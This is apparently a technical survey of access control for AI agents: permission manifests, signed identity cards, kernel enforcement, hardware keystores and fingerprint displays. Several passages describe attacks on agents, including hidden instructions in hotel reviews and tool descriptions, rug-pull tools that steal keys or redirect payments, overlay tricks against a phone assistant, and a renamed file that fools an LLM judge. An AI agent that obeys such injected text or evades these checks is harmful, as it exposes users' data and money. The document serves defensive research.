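A permission such as "network access" doesn't describe what an agent uses it for, such as booking hotels, so InterSAGE uses two vocabularies. System capabilities, such as `fs.read` (read files) and `network.fetch` (retrieve something over the network), come from a closed list, and software can enforce them. Semantic tags, such as "legal-review" or "financial-analysis", describe what an agent is good at. Developers can invent new tags, and other agents can use them to search for a suitable partner, but tags grant no access, so a developer cannot gain permissions by choosing an impressive one. Mei, the user in the earlier example, most wants to know whether the agent will only book hotels, but the enforceable vocabulary cannot express that limit.

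Agents also acquire abilities from other companies. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that somebody installs in an agent. A tool is an outside service that the agent calls, such as a currency converter. In *InterSAGE*, Zou and colleagues give each skill and tool its own signed manifest. A skill's author signs a list of the permissions the skill needs and the abilities it adds, and a hash of its code. The company that runs a tool signs a similar list with the service's address and a hash of its interface description, which sets out the commands the tool accepts.

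Suppose another company's agent finds Larkstay's in a directory. Before they interact, the other side checks each skill and tool manifest that Larkstay's agent presents. Each manifest must have a valid issuer's signature and must name Larkstay's agent, which prevents the reuse of a manifest issued to another agent. It must also be unexpired and unrevoked, and require only permissions within the agent's S_max. A skill that needs the camera would fail, because the camera is not in Larkstay's manifest.

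These checks show who signed a manifest and whether it fits within the agent's limits, but not whether the skill does only what its author listed. They also assume a level of security that many tool providers have not reached. Many agents connect to tools through servers that use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, about 41% of which offered their tools without authentication.

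### What "minimal" means when the tasks are unknown

The registration rule requires a *minimal* boundary. This is an application of least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its work. For an ordinary program, those permissions are fixed, at least in principle, because someone could read the code and list every protected operation. But an agent chooses its steps after it receives a task, so the permissions it needs depend on a plan that does not exist at registration.

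Wei and Xiong add that an agent can have only the permissions its plan requires and still have too many, because the plan may require more than the task does. In their example, an agent could draft a report on the local machine from approved records, or send the same records to an outside analysis service. The second plan requires permission to disclose the records, but the first avoids disclosing them. They therefore argue that least privilege should apply to the whole plan, not to each separate call.

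Larkstay's short manifest limits what its developer can offer users. Mei might ask for a hotel near her Friday meeting, which requires her calendar. She might ask the agent to send the booking to her friend Jun, which requires her contacts. Or she might want a small inn that takes payment only on its own website, whose domain is not on the list. The phone would refuse all three requests, even though they are reasonable. An agent that compares prices across the open web could hardly work under Aura's rule, because no finite list contains every hotel's site.

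Larkstay could add the calendar, the contacts and a few thousand hotel domains to its manifest. If a hotel review then contained hidden instructions to send Mei's contacts to one of those domains, the manifest would not stop the agent, because it lists both the contacts and the domain. Under the original list, the agent could not have read the contacts.

Aura makes the choice easier by setting permissions at two levels. The manifest limits what the agent may do across all tasks, and for each step a language model derives the smallest set of permissions from the user's instruction. Larkstay could then list the calendar in its manifest without the agent seeing it on every booking. But models can't yet do this reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test called AuthBench, in which coding agents frequently left out permissions a task needed and included ones it didn't. A manifest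 that is too broad therefore increases the number of unneeded permissions the model could grant by mistake.

### Limits on effects instead of access

Even Larkstay's short list permits a lot of harm. An agent allowed to start payments and contact the booking server can reserve a non-refundable suite for 4,000 euros when Mei wanted a room for 150. The payment permission doesn't limit the amount or the recipient.

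Wei and Xiong want an agent's authority to be defined by its permitted effects: which data it may read, who it may disclose them to, what it may change and how much money it may spend. Mei's permission for the booking would then be something like "pay up to 200 euros to this hotel". This would not cover the suite or a payment of 20 euros to a stranger.

Spending limits require the phone to keep a running account, which a plain list of permissions does not. If Mei's phone gives the same task to two agents and lets each spend 200 euros, she may end up paying 400. The phone has to keep one shared budget and, before each payment, check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, so that the two agents cannot both claim the same 200 euros. If a payment times out, the money may or may not have left the account, so the phone should keep the amount reserved until it finds out. Otherwise a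 second attempt could charge Mei twice.

The registry signs the manifest months before Mei chooses a hotel, so the manifest cannot include her hotel or her price. It could set a ceiling, such as 2,000 euros per booking, and limit recipients to hotels. The phone would then add the narrower limit for each task. A manifest with such limits would be more useful than a bare `payment.start`, but somebody has to describe correctly what each operation does. If a command called "hold room" charges the card, a limit on payments will not stop it unless the description includes the charge. Wei and Xiong prove that, if such descriptions are true, their model enforces its limits. They have not measured it in a deployed system.

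### How accurate are declarations in practice?

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A skill's author can list tools in a field at the top of the instruction file. The field looks like a manifest, but it tells the agent which tools it may use without asking the user, and in at least one major agent all other tools remain available. Nobody checks the list against the contents of the skill.

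The researchers had a language model read each skill in full and infer what it could do, then compared the result with the author's list. Of the 6,061 skills whose header they could read, 770 (12.7%) listed anything.

| Declarations compared with the skill's contents | Skills (of 770) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 166 | 22% |
| Left something out | 300 | 39% |
| Listed something unnecessary | 147 | 19% |
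| Both errors | 157 | 20% |

Of the declarations, 59% left something out and 39% included something unnecessary. The most common omissions were the ability to run system commands and the ability to send data over the network, two of the most dangerous capabilities. The most common unnecessary entry was the ability to read files. The format has no entry for reading passwords and other credentials, although 13% of all the skills showed signs of doing so.

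Pandey and colleagues recount that earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and 199,295 Amazon Alexa skills all found the opposite pattern, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. Cautious Android developers ask for too much because an app fails when it tries to use a permission it hasn't declared, whereas an agent skill works just as well without declaring it.

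Aura would enforce its manifests, so developers would have the same incentive as on Android, and the registry should expect requests that are too broad. The 59% figure is a good argument against voluntary lists, but it does not predict how developers would fill in compulsory ones.

The exact percentages depend on a scanner that the researchers' own company, Metano Labs, built and that no outside party evaluated. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, they also found incomplete declarations. Of the declaring skills, 91 used at least one ability that could be declared, and 54 of those used one that they had not declared. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations left something out, against 31% on skillsmp, so an average over both describes neither very well.

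*SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them (9.6%) included actions beyond what their task required. Most of these actions came from the skills' written instructions, not from program code. A registry that scans only an agent's code would therefore miss many such actions.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces infer a skill's abilities from its contents rather than rely on the author's list, and that they review dangerous combinations first. Half the skills they examined could run system commands, which is too many to review closely. Only 397 could both read credentials and send data out, and people could review those by hand. An agent registry could take the same approach to manifests.

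### Generating the manifest from the code

If developers are bad at writing these manifests, software might write them instead. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a manifest generator for MCP servers. They developed a short vocabulary of capabilities, such as reading files, running commands and using the camera, by matching published uses of AI agents to Android permissions and adapting those permissions to desktop computers. The generator has a language model read a server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest with a reason for every entry. A stronger model then merges the drafts. In the cases the researchers describe, merging mainly removed capabilities that the server did not need.

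They ran it on 296 popular servers and sent the manifests for 96 of them to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which is 17 of the 21 developers who reached a verdict. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. No developer reported a missing capability.

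Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each researcher eight hours. The generator agreed with them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Easy decisions inflate this figure, because most servers plainly do not need a camera or a microphone, and each such "no" counts as a correct answer. For a registry, how often the whole list is right matters more. The generator matched the handwritten manifest completely for 28 of the 48 servers (58%) and differed by one entry for another 14.

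By the researchers' count, 23 of the 29 errors were omissions and six were unnecessary entries. An omission makes the program fail until somebody corrects the list, while an unnecessary entry leaves a hole that nobody may notice, so this would be the safer way to be wrong. (The precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 that they also report would normally point the other way, to more unnecessary entries than omissions.)

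An accurate list of permissions can still be too coarse to be much use. In the generated manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% needed to read environment variables (settings that often include passwords for other services) and 74% needed to read files. These permissions are so common that a reviewer learns little from seeing them listed. One developer objected that the generator had requested all environment variables when the server used only certain ones.

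AgentBound deals with this by narrowing the general capability when the program runs. For example, the manifest might allow file reading, and the user then approves a particular folder. A developer can enter a fixed web address in advance, but the user has to approve anything that changes between runs. This works better than Aura's finite list for an agent that compares hotels across many websites, but it leaves the decision to the user, who may well click "approve" without reading.

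The whole experiment cost $99.25 in model fees, including a second run with Android's full vocabulary. At that price, a registry could generate its own manifest for every submission and ask the developer to explain any differences. But drafting manifests from honest developers' code is a fairly easy test. A dishonest developer could write code or comments to mislead the model, and Bühler and colleagues did not test for that.

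### Changes after approval

An agent can change after approval. Its developer may add a tool, a tool's owner may edit the description that the agent reads, or a company may replace the underlying language model. In what security researchers call a rug pull, an attacker offers a harmless tool, waits until people trust it, and then changes it.

Bühler and colleagues tested a weather tool whose description changed after the third call, adding an instruction for the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve the secret keys in it. AgentBound blocked the attack because the tool had no permission to read that file. AgentBound did not block an attack that used a time-of-day tool, whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The agent used a separate wallet tool that had permission to make transfers, so no tool exceeded its manifest. Fixed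 limits therefore stop changes that require new permissions, but not changes in how an agent uses its existing permissions.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes to detect the change itself. For each tool, the system records an identifier, a version, a hash of the code and the tool's permissions. It puts these records into a standard order and format, so that the same set of tools always produces the same text, and computes a single hash:

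H = SHA-256(identifier, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

The agent's certificate contains this hash. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if the two differ. If Larkstay's agent adds a web browser from a plug-in store, the certificate stops working, even if the browser needs no new permission. The same happens if somebody replaces the code of an existing tool but keeps its name and version number. New conversations and stored preferences do not change the hash.

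The method detects changes only in what is hashed. For a tool with public source code, that is the code, but for a closed tool it is only the public description, which gives the name, the version and the commands the tool accepts. The owner of a closed service can therefore change what it does without changing the hash, as long as the description stays the same. A hash of a tool's own code also won't detect a change in an outside library if the tool downloads the latest copy each time somebody installs it. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' study that relied on outside packages, 99% had at least one package without a fixed version.

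Zhou measured the basic check at 97 microseconds. In chains of 5 to 20 agents making real calls to language models, the whole system added less than 0.02% to the running time. It caught all seven attacks in the end-to-end test with no false alarms, though there were only seven and Zhou designed the scenarios. A more private version lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid without revealing every tool it uses. Verifying that proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a call to a language model.

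Swapping the language model is harder to detect, because many agents use a model on somebody else's server and cannot hash it. Zhou's certificate names the provider, model and version. An auditor can then replay recorded requests on the named model and compare the outputs. If a substitute model would give a noticeably different answer to a fraction p of requests, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives the largest p that could plausibly have escaped notice:

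p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Fifty tests bring this down to about 9%, and 200 tests to 2.3%. That is enough to detect that the whole model has been replaced, but much less useful against a model altered to misbehave rarely. The auditor would need about 4,600 tests to rule out, with the same confidence, a model that diverts one booking in a thousand.

Replaying also works only if the genuine model gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou measured the consistency of nine models from seven providers, with 1 meaning identical text, and found scores from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Code came out the same each time, but prose varied so much that Zhou set the pass mark for prose at 0.10. Outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average. This is slightly above the pass mark, although Zhou describes it as well below, so an average substitute would pass on this measure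 alone. Zhou's full test combines four measures of similarity and flags an answer that falls short on any of them, which should catch more substitutes.

Zhou requires a person or organisation to authorise an agent again after a change, and this is the most labour-intensive part of the scheme. Suppose an agent uses ten tools and each changes once a month. It would need a new approval every three days, and a registry with 100,000 such agents would receive about 33,000 requests a day. People cannot review that many carefully. The registry could automatically approve updates that ask for no new permissions, but it would then also have approved the altered time-of-day tool, which asked for none.

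## Issuing the agent's identity card and enforcing its limits on the device

Once the registry has accepted Larkstay's manifest, every phone that installs the booking agent needs a credential, the agent identity card, that carries the manifest's limits. Software on the phone, the agent kernel, has to enforce them. The card and the kernel can block an agent from permissions and websites that its manifest leaves out. They do much less to prevent misuse of the access an agent legitimately has, and a 2026 experiment found that putting the agent's key behind a hardware interface does not solve that problem either.

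### What the card contains

Zou and colleagues define the card as the registry's signature over three items:

card = Sign_registry(identifier ∥ public key ∥ S_max)

The symbol ∥ means that the items are joined into one piece of data, which the registry then signs. Because a single signature covers all three items, changing any of them invalidates the signature. This prevents Larkstay from adding the contacts permission to its card and an impostor from swapping in a different public key.

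In Aura, each identifier represents one combination of developer, app and user account. Mei and her friend Jun therefore have different cards for the same Larkstay agent, and the registry can withdraw one without affecting the other. However, the registry receives a request for each account that installs an agent, so it could compile a list of the agents each person uses.

InterSAGE keeps the formula but has to cover agents that run on company servers, where there may be no phone and no single user. It ties the agent's identity card to four facts, each controlled by a different party.

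| Fact | Who controls it | What the registry does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, through its signing key | Checks that the developer has enrolled |
| Code | The system that builds the program | Checks the hash of the code |
| Operator | The person who deploys the agent | Checks a login through a service such as Google or GitHub |
| Context | The platform that runs the agent | Records the customer, environment and region |

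Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who gains control of one of these does not gain the others. For example, somebody who steals a travel agency's login still cannot pass off their own program as Larkstay's. The argument holds for the first three but is weaker for the context. The paper says every binding has its own verifiable signature, but for the context it describes only a record made by the registry.

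The two designs also treat updates differently. Aura identifies the app by its code signature, so an update that Larkstay signs with the same key could keep the old card. InterSAGE uses a hash, which changes with every version, so each update would need a new card. That is more work for the registry, but it prevents someone who steals Larkstay's signing key from quietly running a new program under an existing card.

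### How a phone obtains a card

Mei's phone requests the card when she installs the agent or first logs in to it. The phone creates a key pair in secure hardware for this copy of the agent and sends the public key to the registry with Larkstay's signed manifest. The agent kernel has only a handle, a reference it uses to request signatures from the hardware, and never holds the private key.

The kernel stores the card and links it to the operating system's record of the app, which consists of the user ID that Android assigns to each installed app and the signature on the app's package. When a program later requests use of the key, the kernel identifies the program and checks it against that record. If a torch app had obtained the handle, the kernel would reject its request because its user ID would be different.

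Giving each copy its own key limits the damage from a theft. A thief who extracted the key from Mei's phone could impersonate her copy of the agent, but not Jun's.

The published procedure does not require proof that the new key is in secure hardware. Larkstay's signed manifest is the same file on every phone, so someone with a modified phone could copy it and request a card for a key stored in an ordinary file. The phone's hardware can attest that a genuine agent kernel is running, and Zou and colleagues suggest that agents and online services check this before they release sensitive data. The registry could require the same attestation, extended to cover the new key, before it signs a card.

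### Fixing the registry's key in the start-up chain

A phone checks each card against the registry's public root key. Malware that replaced this key with its own could sign cards for any agent, with any limits, and the kernel would accept them.

Aura therefore builds the root key into the chain of start-up checks. Each stage verifies the next, so an earlier stage will check any replacement key. An attacker cannot sign the altered version without the manufacturer's private key, so the agent kernel will not load at the next restart. This also protects revocation, because the kernel accepts withdrawal notices only from the registry whose key it holds.

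This also makes the root key hard to replace for legitimate reasons. If someone stole the registry's private key, every phone would need a system update, and phones that no longer receive updates would go on trusting the stolen key. Secure boot also checks software only as it loads, so it does not catch an attacker who later exploits a bug in the running system.

### One booking, check by check

When the phone starts, the system agent presents its card to the kernel and receives a session token, a temporary pass valid only for that running program. When Mei asks for a room in Chengdu, the system agent shows its token and calls Larkstay's agent. The kernel verifies Larkstay's card, loads its S_max as the limit for the session and gives Larkstay's agent a token too.

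Both agents must send their tokens with every sensitive request. The kernel identifies the requesting program from the operating system's records, not from what the program reports about itself, and rejects a token that comes from any process other than the one that received it. If Larkstay's agent crashes, its token expires and the agent has to authenticate again.

Suppose the agent has found a room and wants to pay. Zou and colleagues describe five checks:

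1. The system agent's language model works out which permissions this step requires, here P_req = {payment.start}. The kernel checks that P_req ⊆ S_max, meaning that everything requested is also in the card's limits.
2. If the agent does not yet hold the payment permission, the kernel pauses and asks Mei.
3. The price and the hotel's payment details came from outside the system agent, so the kernel has marked them as untrusted. It asks Mei to confirm them before they go into a payment.
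4. The kernel holds the network request before any data leaves the phone and compares the destination with the domains in the manifest. The payment processor is on the list.
5. A second use of a language model compares the proposed action with Mei's request and the steps so far. It either passes the action or asks Mei to confirm.

The comparisons with S_max and the domain list need no judgement, so clever wording in a hotel review cannot change their result. The last check does involve judgement, and it makes mistakes. In Aura's test, one of the two routine tasks that failed did so because this check rejected a harmless action. (By design it can only pass an action or ask the user, but in the tests it also stopped tasks outright.)

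The third check might interrupt Mei far too often. Aura counts every outgoing network request as sensitive and treats everything from third-party apps and the web as untrusted. Taken literally, the rule would require Mei to confirm when the agent looks up a room using a number that Larkstay's server had just supplied. A practical version would probably let the agent send data back to the domain it came from without confirmation.

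Aura has an optional faster mode for the semantic check. Once an action of a given type has passed, the kernel lets later actions of that type through immediately and checks them in the background. If a check fails, the kernel stops doing this and warns the user. That may be acceptable for reading a calendar, but a payment would already have gone through by the time the user was warned.

### A request outside the boundary

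Now suppose that a hotel's description contains hidden text telling the agent to find the latest bank code in Mei's messages and send it to `collect.example`. The agent obeys and asks to read her messages:

{sms.read} ⊄ S_max

The kernel rejects the request immediately without prompting Mei, so a scammer on the phone cannot talk her into approving it. If the agent tried to send other information to `collect.example`, the kernel would drop the request because the domain is not in the manifest, and would show Mei a security alert. The same would happen if a bug or a dishonest update caused the request, since neither check depends on why the agent made it.

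The domain check covers only the destination's name. If Larkstay had listed the general address of a large cloud storage service, the agent could upload Mei's details to an attacker's folder there, and the kernel would allow it because the domain is permitted. A manifest gives much better protection when it lists servers that only the developer controls.

### Why combined limits can only shrink

The developer, the operator and the phone may each set limits for the same agent. In *AgentKernel*, Zou and colleagues combine them by intersection, which keeps only what appears in every set:

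S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the developer declared, S_ops is what the operator allows, and S_ctx is what the current situation permits. Suppose Larkstay declares location, calendar and payment, a travel agency allows location and payment, and the phone permits only location while Mei is browsing. The agent gets only location, because it is the only permission in all three sets.

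The phone intersects the sets of permissions, so an additional set can only remove permissions. If the agency mistakenly writes a rule that allows everything, the agent still cannot read contacts, because Larkstay never declared them. If the phone combined the sets by union instead, that rule would let the agent do anything.

Each permission set is signed, so nobody further down the chain can alter it without forging a signature. The developer signs its maximum set, the registry signs the card after checking that it fits within that maximum, and the kernel signs the session token. However, a thief with the registry's private key could sign a card with any limits.

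InterSAGE applies the same rule when two agents, A and B, work together:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(B)

S_policy is the set of permissions that the receiving agent's rules allow. The intersection stops an agent with few permissions from getting around its limits by calling one with more, but it also prevents a lot of useful cooperation. If a calendar agent without the payment permission asks Larkstay's agent to book a room, the session has no payment permission either, although the call was made to pay for the room. Developers might respond by declaring permissions that their agents need only for such calls, which would loosen every boundary.

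AgentKernel has a similar problem with skills, which are add-on packages. It gives a workflow only the permissions that all its skills share. If one skill may only read files and another may only use the network, they share no permissions and the workflow can do nothing. Applying each skill's limits while that skill runs would avoid this, but the kernel would then have to track what data passes from one skill to the next.

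InterSAGE's procedure for starting a session between agents on different machines could also let one agent impersonate another. Each agent has to prove that it holds the private key for its card, normally by signing a random number chosen by the other side, as a developer does at enrolment. In the steps Zou and colleagues give, however, each side signs a number it chose itself. A dishonest agent could pass the number and signature that Larkstay's agent had just sent it to a third agent and pose as Larkstay's. Signing the other side's number together with both agents' identifiers would prevent this. Zou and colleagues have left formal verification of the protocol to later work.

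### Enforcement below the app

Aura checks requests at the Android functions that apps normally use to request protected data and actions. On a laptop or server, an agent's tool may start other programs that make their own requests. For example, a tool described as a document formatter could launch a second program that reads the user's passwords.

AgentKernel enforces a tool's limits in the operating system. Before a tool runs, a privileged guard program computes which files, network addresses and domain lookups the tool may use. It loads this list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs there. The limits apply to the tool and to every program it starts, and the guard pauses any process that breaks them. Zou and colleagues' design does not rely on the tool's description of itself, because the operating system checks what the tool actually requests.

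Support for eBPF is limited on macOS and Windows, so those systems would need another mechanism. The agent must also be unable to bypass the kernel. If an employee leaves a cloud password where a coding agent can read it, the agent may be able to use the cloud service directly. Zou and colleagues hold whoever deploys the system responsible for preventing this.

### What the boundary cannot stop

An agent can do harm without exceeding its limits. For example, Larkstay's agent could steer Mei towards the hotel that pays the highest commission, using only its location and payment permissions and its two listed domains. In *InterSAGE*, Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised capabilities from the protocol's scope and treat it as a failure of the language model.

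The phone also has no control over what happens on the developer's servers. Even if the kernel stops Larkstay's agent from contacting an advertising company, the agent can still send Mei's dates and location to Larkstay's booking server, which needs them, and the server can forward them to the same advertiser. If the agent's language model runs on that server too, the manifest limits little more than a small program that relays messages. Zou and colleagues make this criticism of OpenFang, another system for running agents. When OpenFang forwards a task to an outside agent, it does not control that agent's memory, tools or calls to language models. Aura's kernel would have no more control over Larkstay's server.

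An agent that is allowed to see and tap the screen can do most of what the user can do, so the other limits on it have almost no effect. Without the contacts permission, it can still open the contacts app and read the names on the screen. If it then types them into a messaging app, that app sends them, so the agent's list of allowed domains doesn't block the transfer.

Zou and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with Doubao, the phone assistant described earlier. They installed a malicious app, EavesdropApp, and gave it permission to draw over other apps and use Android's accessibility services. When Doubao opened Gmail on its hidden virtual display, EavesdropApp showed a fake notice about a slow network, with a "Refresh" button, on that display but not on the owner's. Doubao tapped the button, and EavesdropApp could redirect the tap to something else, such as confirming a subscription.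 Checking the tap against S_max would not have revealed the problem, because the assistant had permission to tap.

Aura avoids this by making app agents use declared interfaces. The protection would not apply to any agent that the phone's maker also allowed to control the screen.

### Testing a keystore for agents

Many agents today sign with keys stored in ordinary files, which other programs on the same computer may be able to read. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested agents that signed documents, emails and code changes using keys held in a hardware keystore. The agents could request signatures through the keystore's interface but never received the keys.

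They used AgentDojo, a public set of tests for prompt injection, and wrote 12 scenarios, each pairing one of three user tasks with one of four attacker goals. Each scenario ran four times on each of three language models, both with and without the protective checks, for 144 trials per condition.

| Attacker's goal | Succeeded without checks | Succeeded with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Get a substitute document signed | 16 of 72 (22%) | 0 of 72 |
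| Get a planted document signed before the real task | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Make the agent reveal the private key | 8 of 36 (22%) | 0 of 36 |
| All attacks | 26 of 144 (18%) | 0 of 144 |

In the first two rows, the key was behind the keystore interface even in the trials without checks. Attackers still obtained a signature in 18 of those 108 trials, because the keystore signed whatever the agent submitted. In the third row, the trials without checks stored the key in an ordinary file, whereas the trials with the keystore had no such file to read.

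The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, so that the models' caution would not hide the effect of the checks. They also left out a fourth model, against which only one of 48 attacks had succeeded. The 18% figure therefore does not estimate how often such attacks succeed against agents in normal use.

The zeros for the signing attacks follow almost directly from the design. Before the agent read anything, trusted software recorded the SHA-256 hash of the document the user wanted signed. The keystore's software then refused any document with a different hash. This defence works very well when the user already has the exact document. But Mei cannot approve the exact payment before the agent has found a hotel, though she could set a maximum price in advance. Sambrook and Sovio suggest a similar approach for invoices, in which the user commits to the amount and recipient before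 the agent reads the invoice.

When nobody can specify the document in advance, their system asks a person. They tested this with attacks hidden in tool descriptions, running 30 trials on each of two models. Without the rule, the attacks succeeded in 87% of trials on one model and all trials on the other. With it, none succeeded, but nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so the requests timed out and counted as blocked. In tests of legitimate work, software approved such requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the system stops and waits, but not that people can tell a malicious request from a genuine one.

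The most worrying result for Aura is that renaming a file defeated a semantic check. Sambrook and Sovio used a language model to judge whether each signing request matched the user's instruction, an idea they took partly from Aura. In one test, the user wanted `contract.txt` signed and the attacker substituted `appendix_b.txt`. With the other defences off, the judge reduced the attacker's success rate from 90% to zero. When the researchers renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked none of 60 trials.

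This judge was a small model running on a local computer. It received the document's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents. Aura's check also receives the task's history and might do better, but the Aura experiment did not measure it separately. Until someone measures it, it would be unwise to rely on such a check to prevent anything that a fixed rule or a spending limit could.

Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session tokens directly. They tried to reuse an old login exchange, alter a token, overwrite the user's recorded instruction and exceed the permitted number of signatures. They made 20 attempts at each, and all 80 failed.

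The attack trials ran on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware module, so they do not test how well a physical chip protects a key. The system also passed its functional tests on a real TPM chip. A signature with only the fixed checks took about 10 milliseconds on SoftHSM and 350 milliseconds on the TPM. Adding the semantic check raised these times to about 1.1 and 1.4 seconds. The single local judge handled only 0.8 requests per second, no matter how many agents were waiting.

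These delays hardly matter for signing a contract, but they could add up in a phone assistant. Aura requires an app agent to sign every result it returns to the system agent. If a booking involved 20 results and the phone's hardware were as slow as this TPM, the signatures alone would take seven seconds. A phone's protected area may well be faster, but Aura's timings cannot confirm this because they come from a simulated phone.

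### The limits of trusted hardware

Secure hardware will still sign for a deceived agent, so *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes limiting what such an agent can do with its keys. Each agent has a separate key for each service, and a program outside the agent controls the keys. That program gets the service's address from the live network connection instead of from the language model. If hidden text leads the agent to a fake version of GitHub, a site where developers store code, the agent has no key that works there. The user approves each risky action with a passkey, a credential that people already use to log in to websites without a password.

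Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove to the hardware which program requested a signature, so Ganesan's software checks whether it launched the program itself. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Aura's kernel is better placed to identify the program because it is part of the operating system, but it also depends on the system's records of which program is which.

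The phrase "hardware-backed" also covers several levels of protection. Ganesan distinguishes between hardware that protects only the key and hardware that also isolates the agent's program from other software. The design reports the level of protection with each signature, so a service could accept a weakly protected key for reading public data and require a better-protected one for publishing software. InterSAGE even allows keys to be stored in ordinary files, but Zou and colleagues recommend this only for development and testing.

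The hardware is also vulnerable. An attacker with physical access may be able to tamper with a chip, or an attacker may use a side channel to infer a key from signs such as how long the chip takes to compute or how much power it uses. The design in Zou and colleagues' *AgentKernel* isn't meant to defend against either kind of attack, or against a compromised operating system.

A flaw in one widely used chip could expose the agents on millions of phones at once. The registry would have to replace their keys, and some flaws are in the chip itself, where a software update cannot repair them. Attestation might not help the registry decide which phones to trust, because an attacker who extracted a chip's attestation key could sign the same statements as an uncompromised phone.

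## Showing users which agent they are dealing with

The agent kernel can tell Larkstay's agent from an impostor by checking its card and key. Mei cannot do that herself, so Aura's registration rule calls for the agent to display its card's fingerprint to her. This would do very little to help her spot an impostor, because an impostor can display any fingerprint, Mei has no published value to compare it with, and experience with messaging apps and browsers suggests that she would rarely look. The phone would protect her better if it checked the agent for her and showed her a verified company name when she has a decision to make.

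### How software computes a fingerprint

To make a fingerprint, software hashes the card, shortens the result and writes it in characters a person can read:

fingerprint = encode(truncate(hash(card)))

A full SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long in hexadecimal (the digits 0–9 and letters a–f), so designers usually shorten it. Aura's rule does not specify a hash function, a length or an alphabet.

The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp show a code of 60 digits in groups of five, as Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) explain in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*. Each person's key supplies 30 of the digits, which the apps compute by repeating a hash 5,200 times. This takes a legitimate user's phone very little work, but a forger searching for a key with a similar code has to repeat it for every key they try.

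### Why a fake agent can show the right code

In Signal, Mei's own phone computes the code from the key it received. If an attacker has substituted another key, her code no longer matches her friend's, and the attacker cannot change what her phone displays. Under Aura's rule, the agent that Mei is trying to check displays the code itself. A fake Larkstay agent can therefore show the genuine agent's code, which anyone who receives the card can compute.

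Only the holder of the private key can answer a fresh challenge, and the operating system has to check the answer. After that check, reading a code off the agent's screen gives the operating system no further information.

The display does not help Mei detect an ordinary app that only pretends to be Larkstay's agent, which is when she most needs help. Such an app never asks the kernel for a session, so the kernel has no card to reject. The app could show her a chat window and a plausible fingerprint, then ask for her bank card number.

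Zou and colleagues let the kernel export a signed summary of an agent's activity for use in a dispute. The summary includes the fingerprint of the responsible card, and this fingerprint is reliable because the kernel supplies it.

### A different code on every phone

Under Aura's definition of the card, Mei and Jun have separate cards for the same Larkstay agent, so they see different fingerprints. Larkstay therefore cannot print a single correct code on its website.

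Mei's code would also change if she reinstalled the agent, because her phone would generate a new key. In *InterSAGE*, by Zou and colleagues, an agent that changes its key gets a new card, and the fingerprint changes too. Even if Mei had written down the old code, she could not tell a routine replacement from an attack.

A code unique to Mei's phone is harder to copy in advance, but if she doesn't know what her code should be, a fake agent can show her any string of the right length.

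Fingerprints of other things would be more stable:

| Fingerprint of | Who sees the same code | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card | One user, on one installation | When the phone makes a new key or the registry issues a new card |
| Developer key | Everyone who uses any of the developer's agents | When the developer replaces the key |
| Code package | Everyone with the same version | With every update |

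Larkstay could publish either of the last two. The developer key would suit people better because it might stay the same for years, although it would not distinguish one Larkstay agent from another. A published code is also the easiest to copy, so the phone would have to compute it from the installed package and display it outside the agent's window. But a phone that can do this can also compare the code with the registry's record, so Mei would not need to check it herself.

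### Do people compare codes?

Users mostly don't check the identity information they are shown. Turner and colleagues cite an inquiry by the security researcher Peter Gutmann at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. These users logged in to servers through SSH, a program that shows a server's key fingerprint so that the user can check it. Staff could not recall or find a record of any user checking a fingerprint through a separate channel.

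People also make mistakes when a researcher shows them two codes to compare. Turner and colleagues showed 162 online participants two simulated phone screens side by side and asked whether the numbers matched. Each participant judged 20 pairs, all of the same length. Twelve pairs were identical, four were random, and four differed in a single group of five digits just after the middle, where earlier research suggested people pay least attention.

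| Length of code | Near matches that participants accepted | Hash computations needed to forge one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | about 500 million |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | about 5 × 10²⁸ |

At 60 digits, 17 of the 54 participants accepted all four forgeries. A laptop could produce the 20-digit near match in minutes, but the 60-digit one is far beyond an ordinary criminal, so the error rates matter most for targets of very powerful attackers. The rates probably understate the problem in daily life, though, because the participants had no other task and a fifth of their pairs were near matches. Under Aura's rule, a fake agent can copy the code exactly, so it doesn't need a near match.

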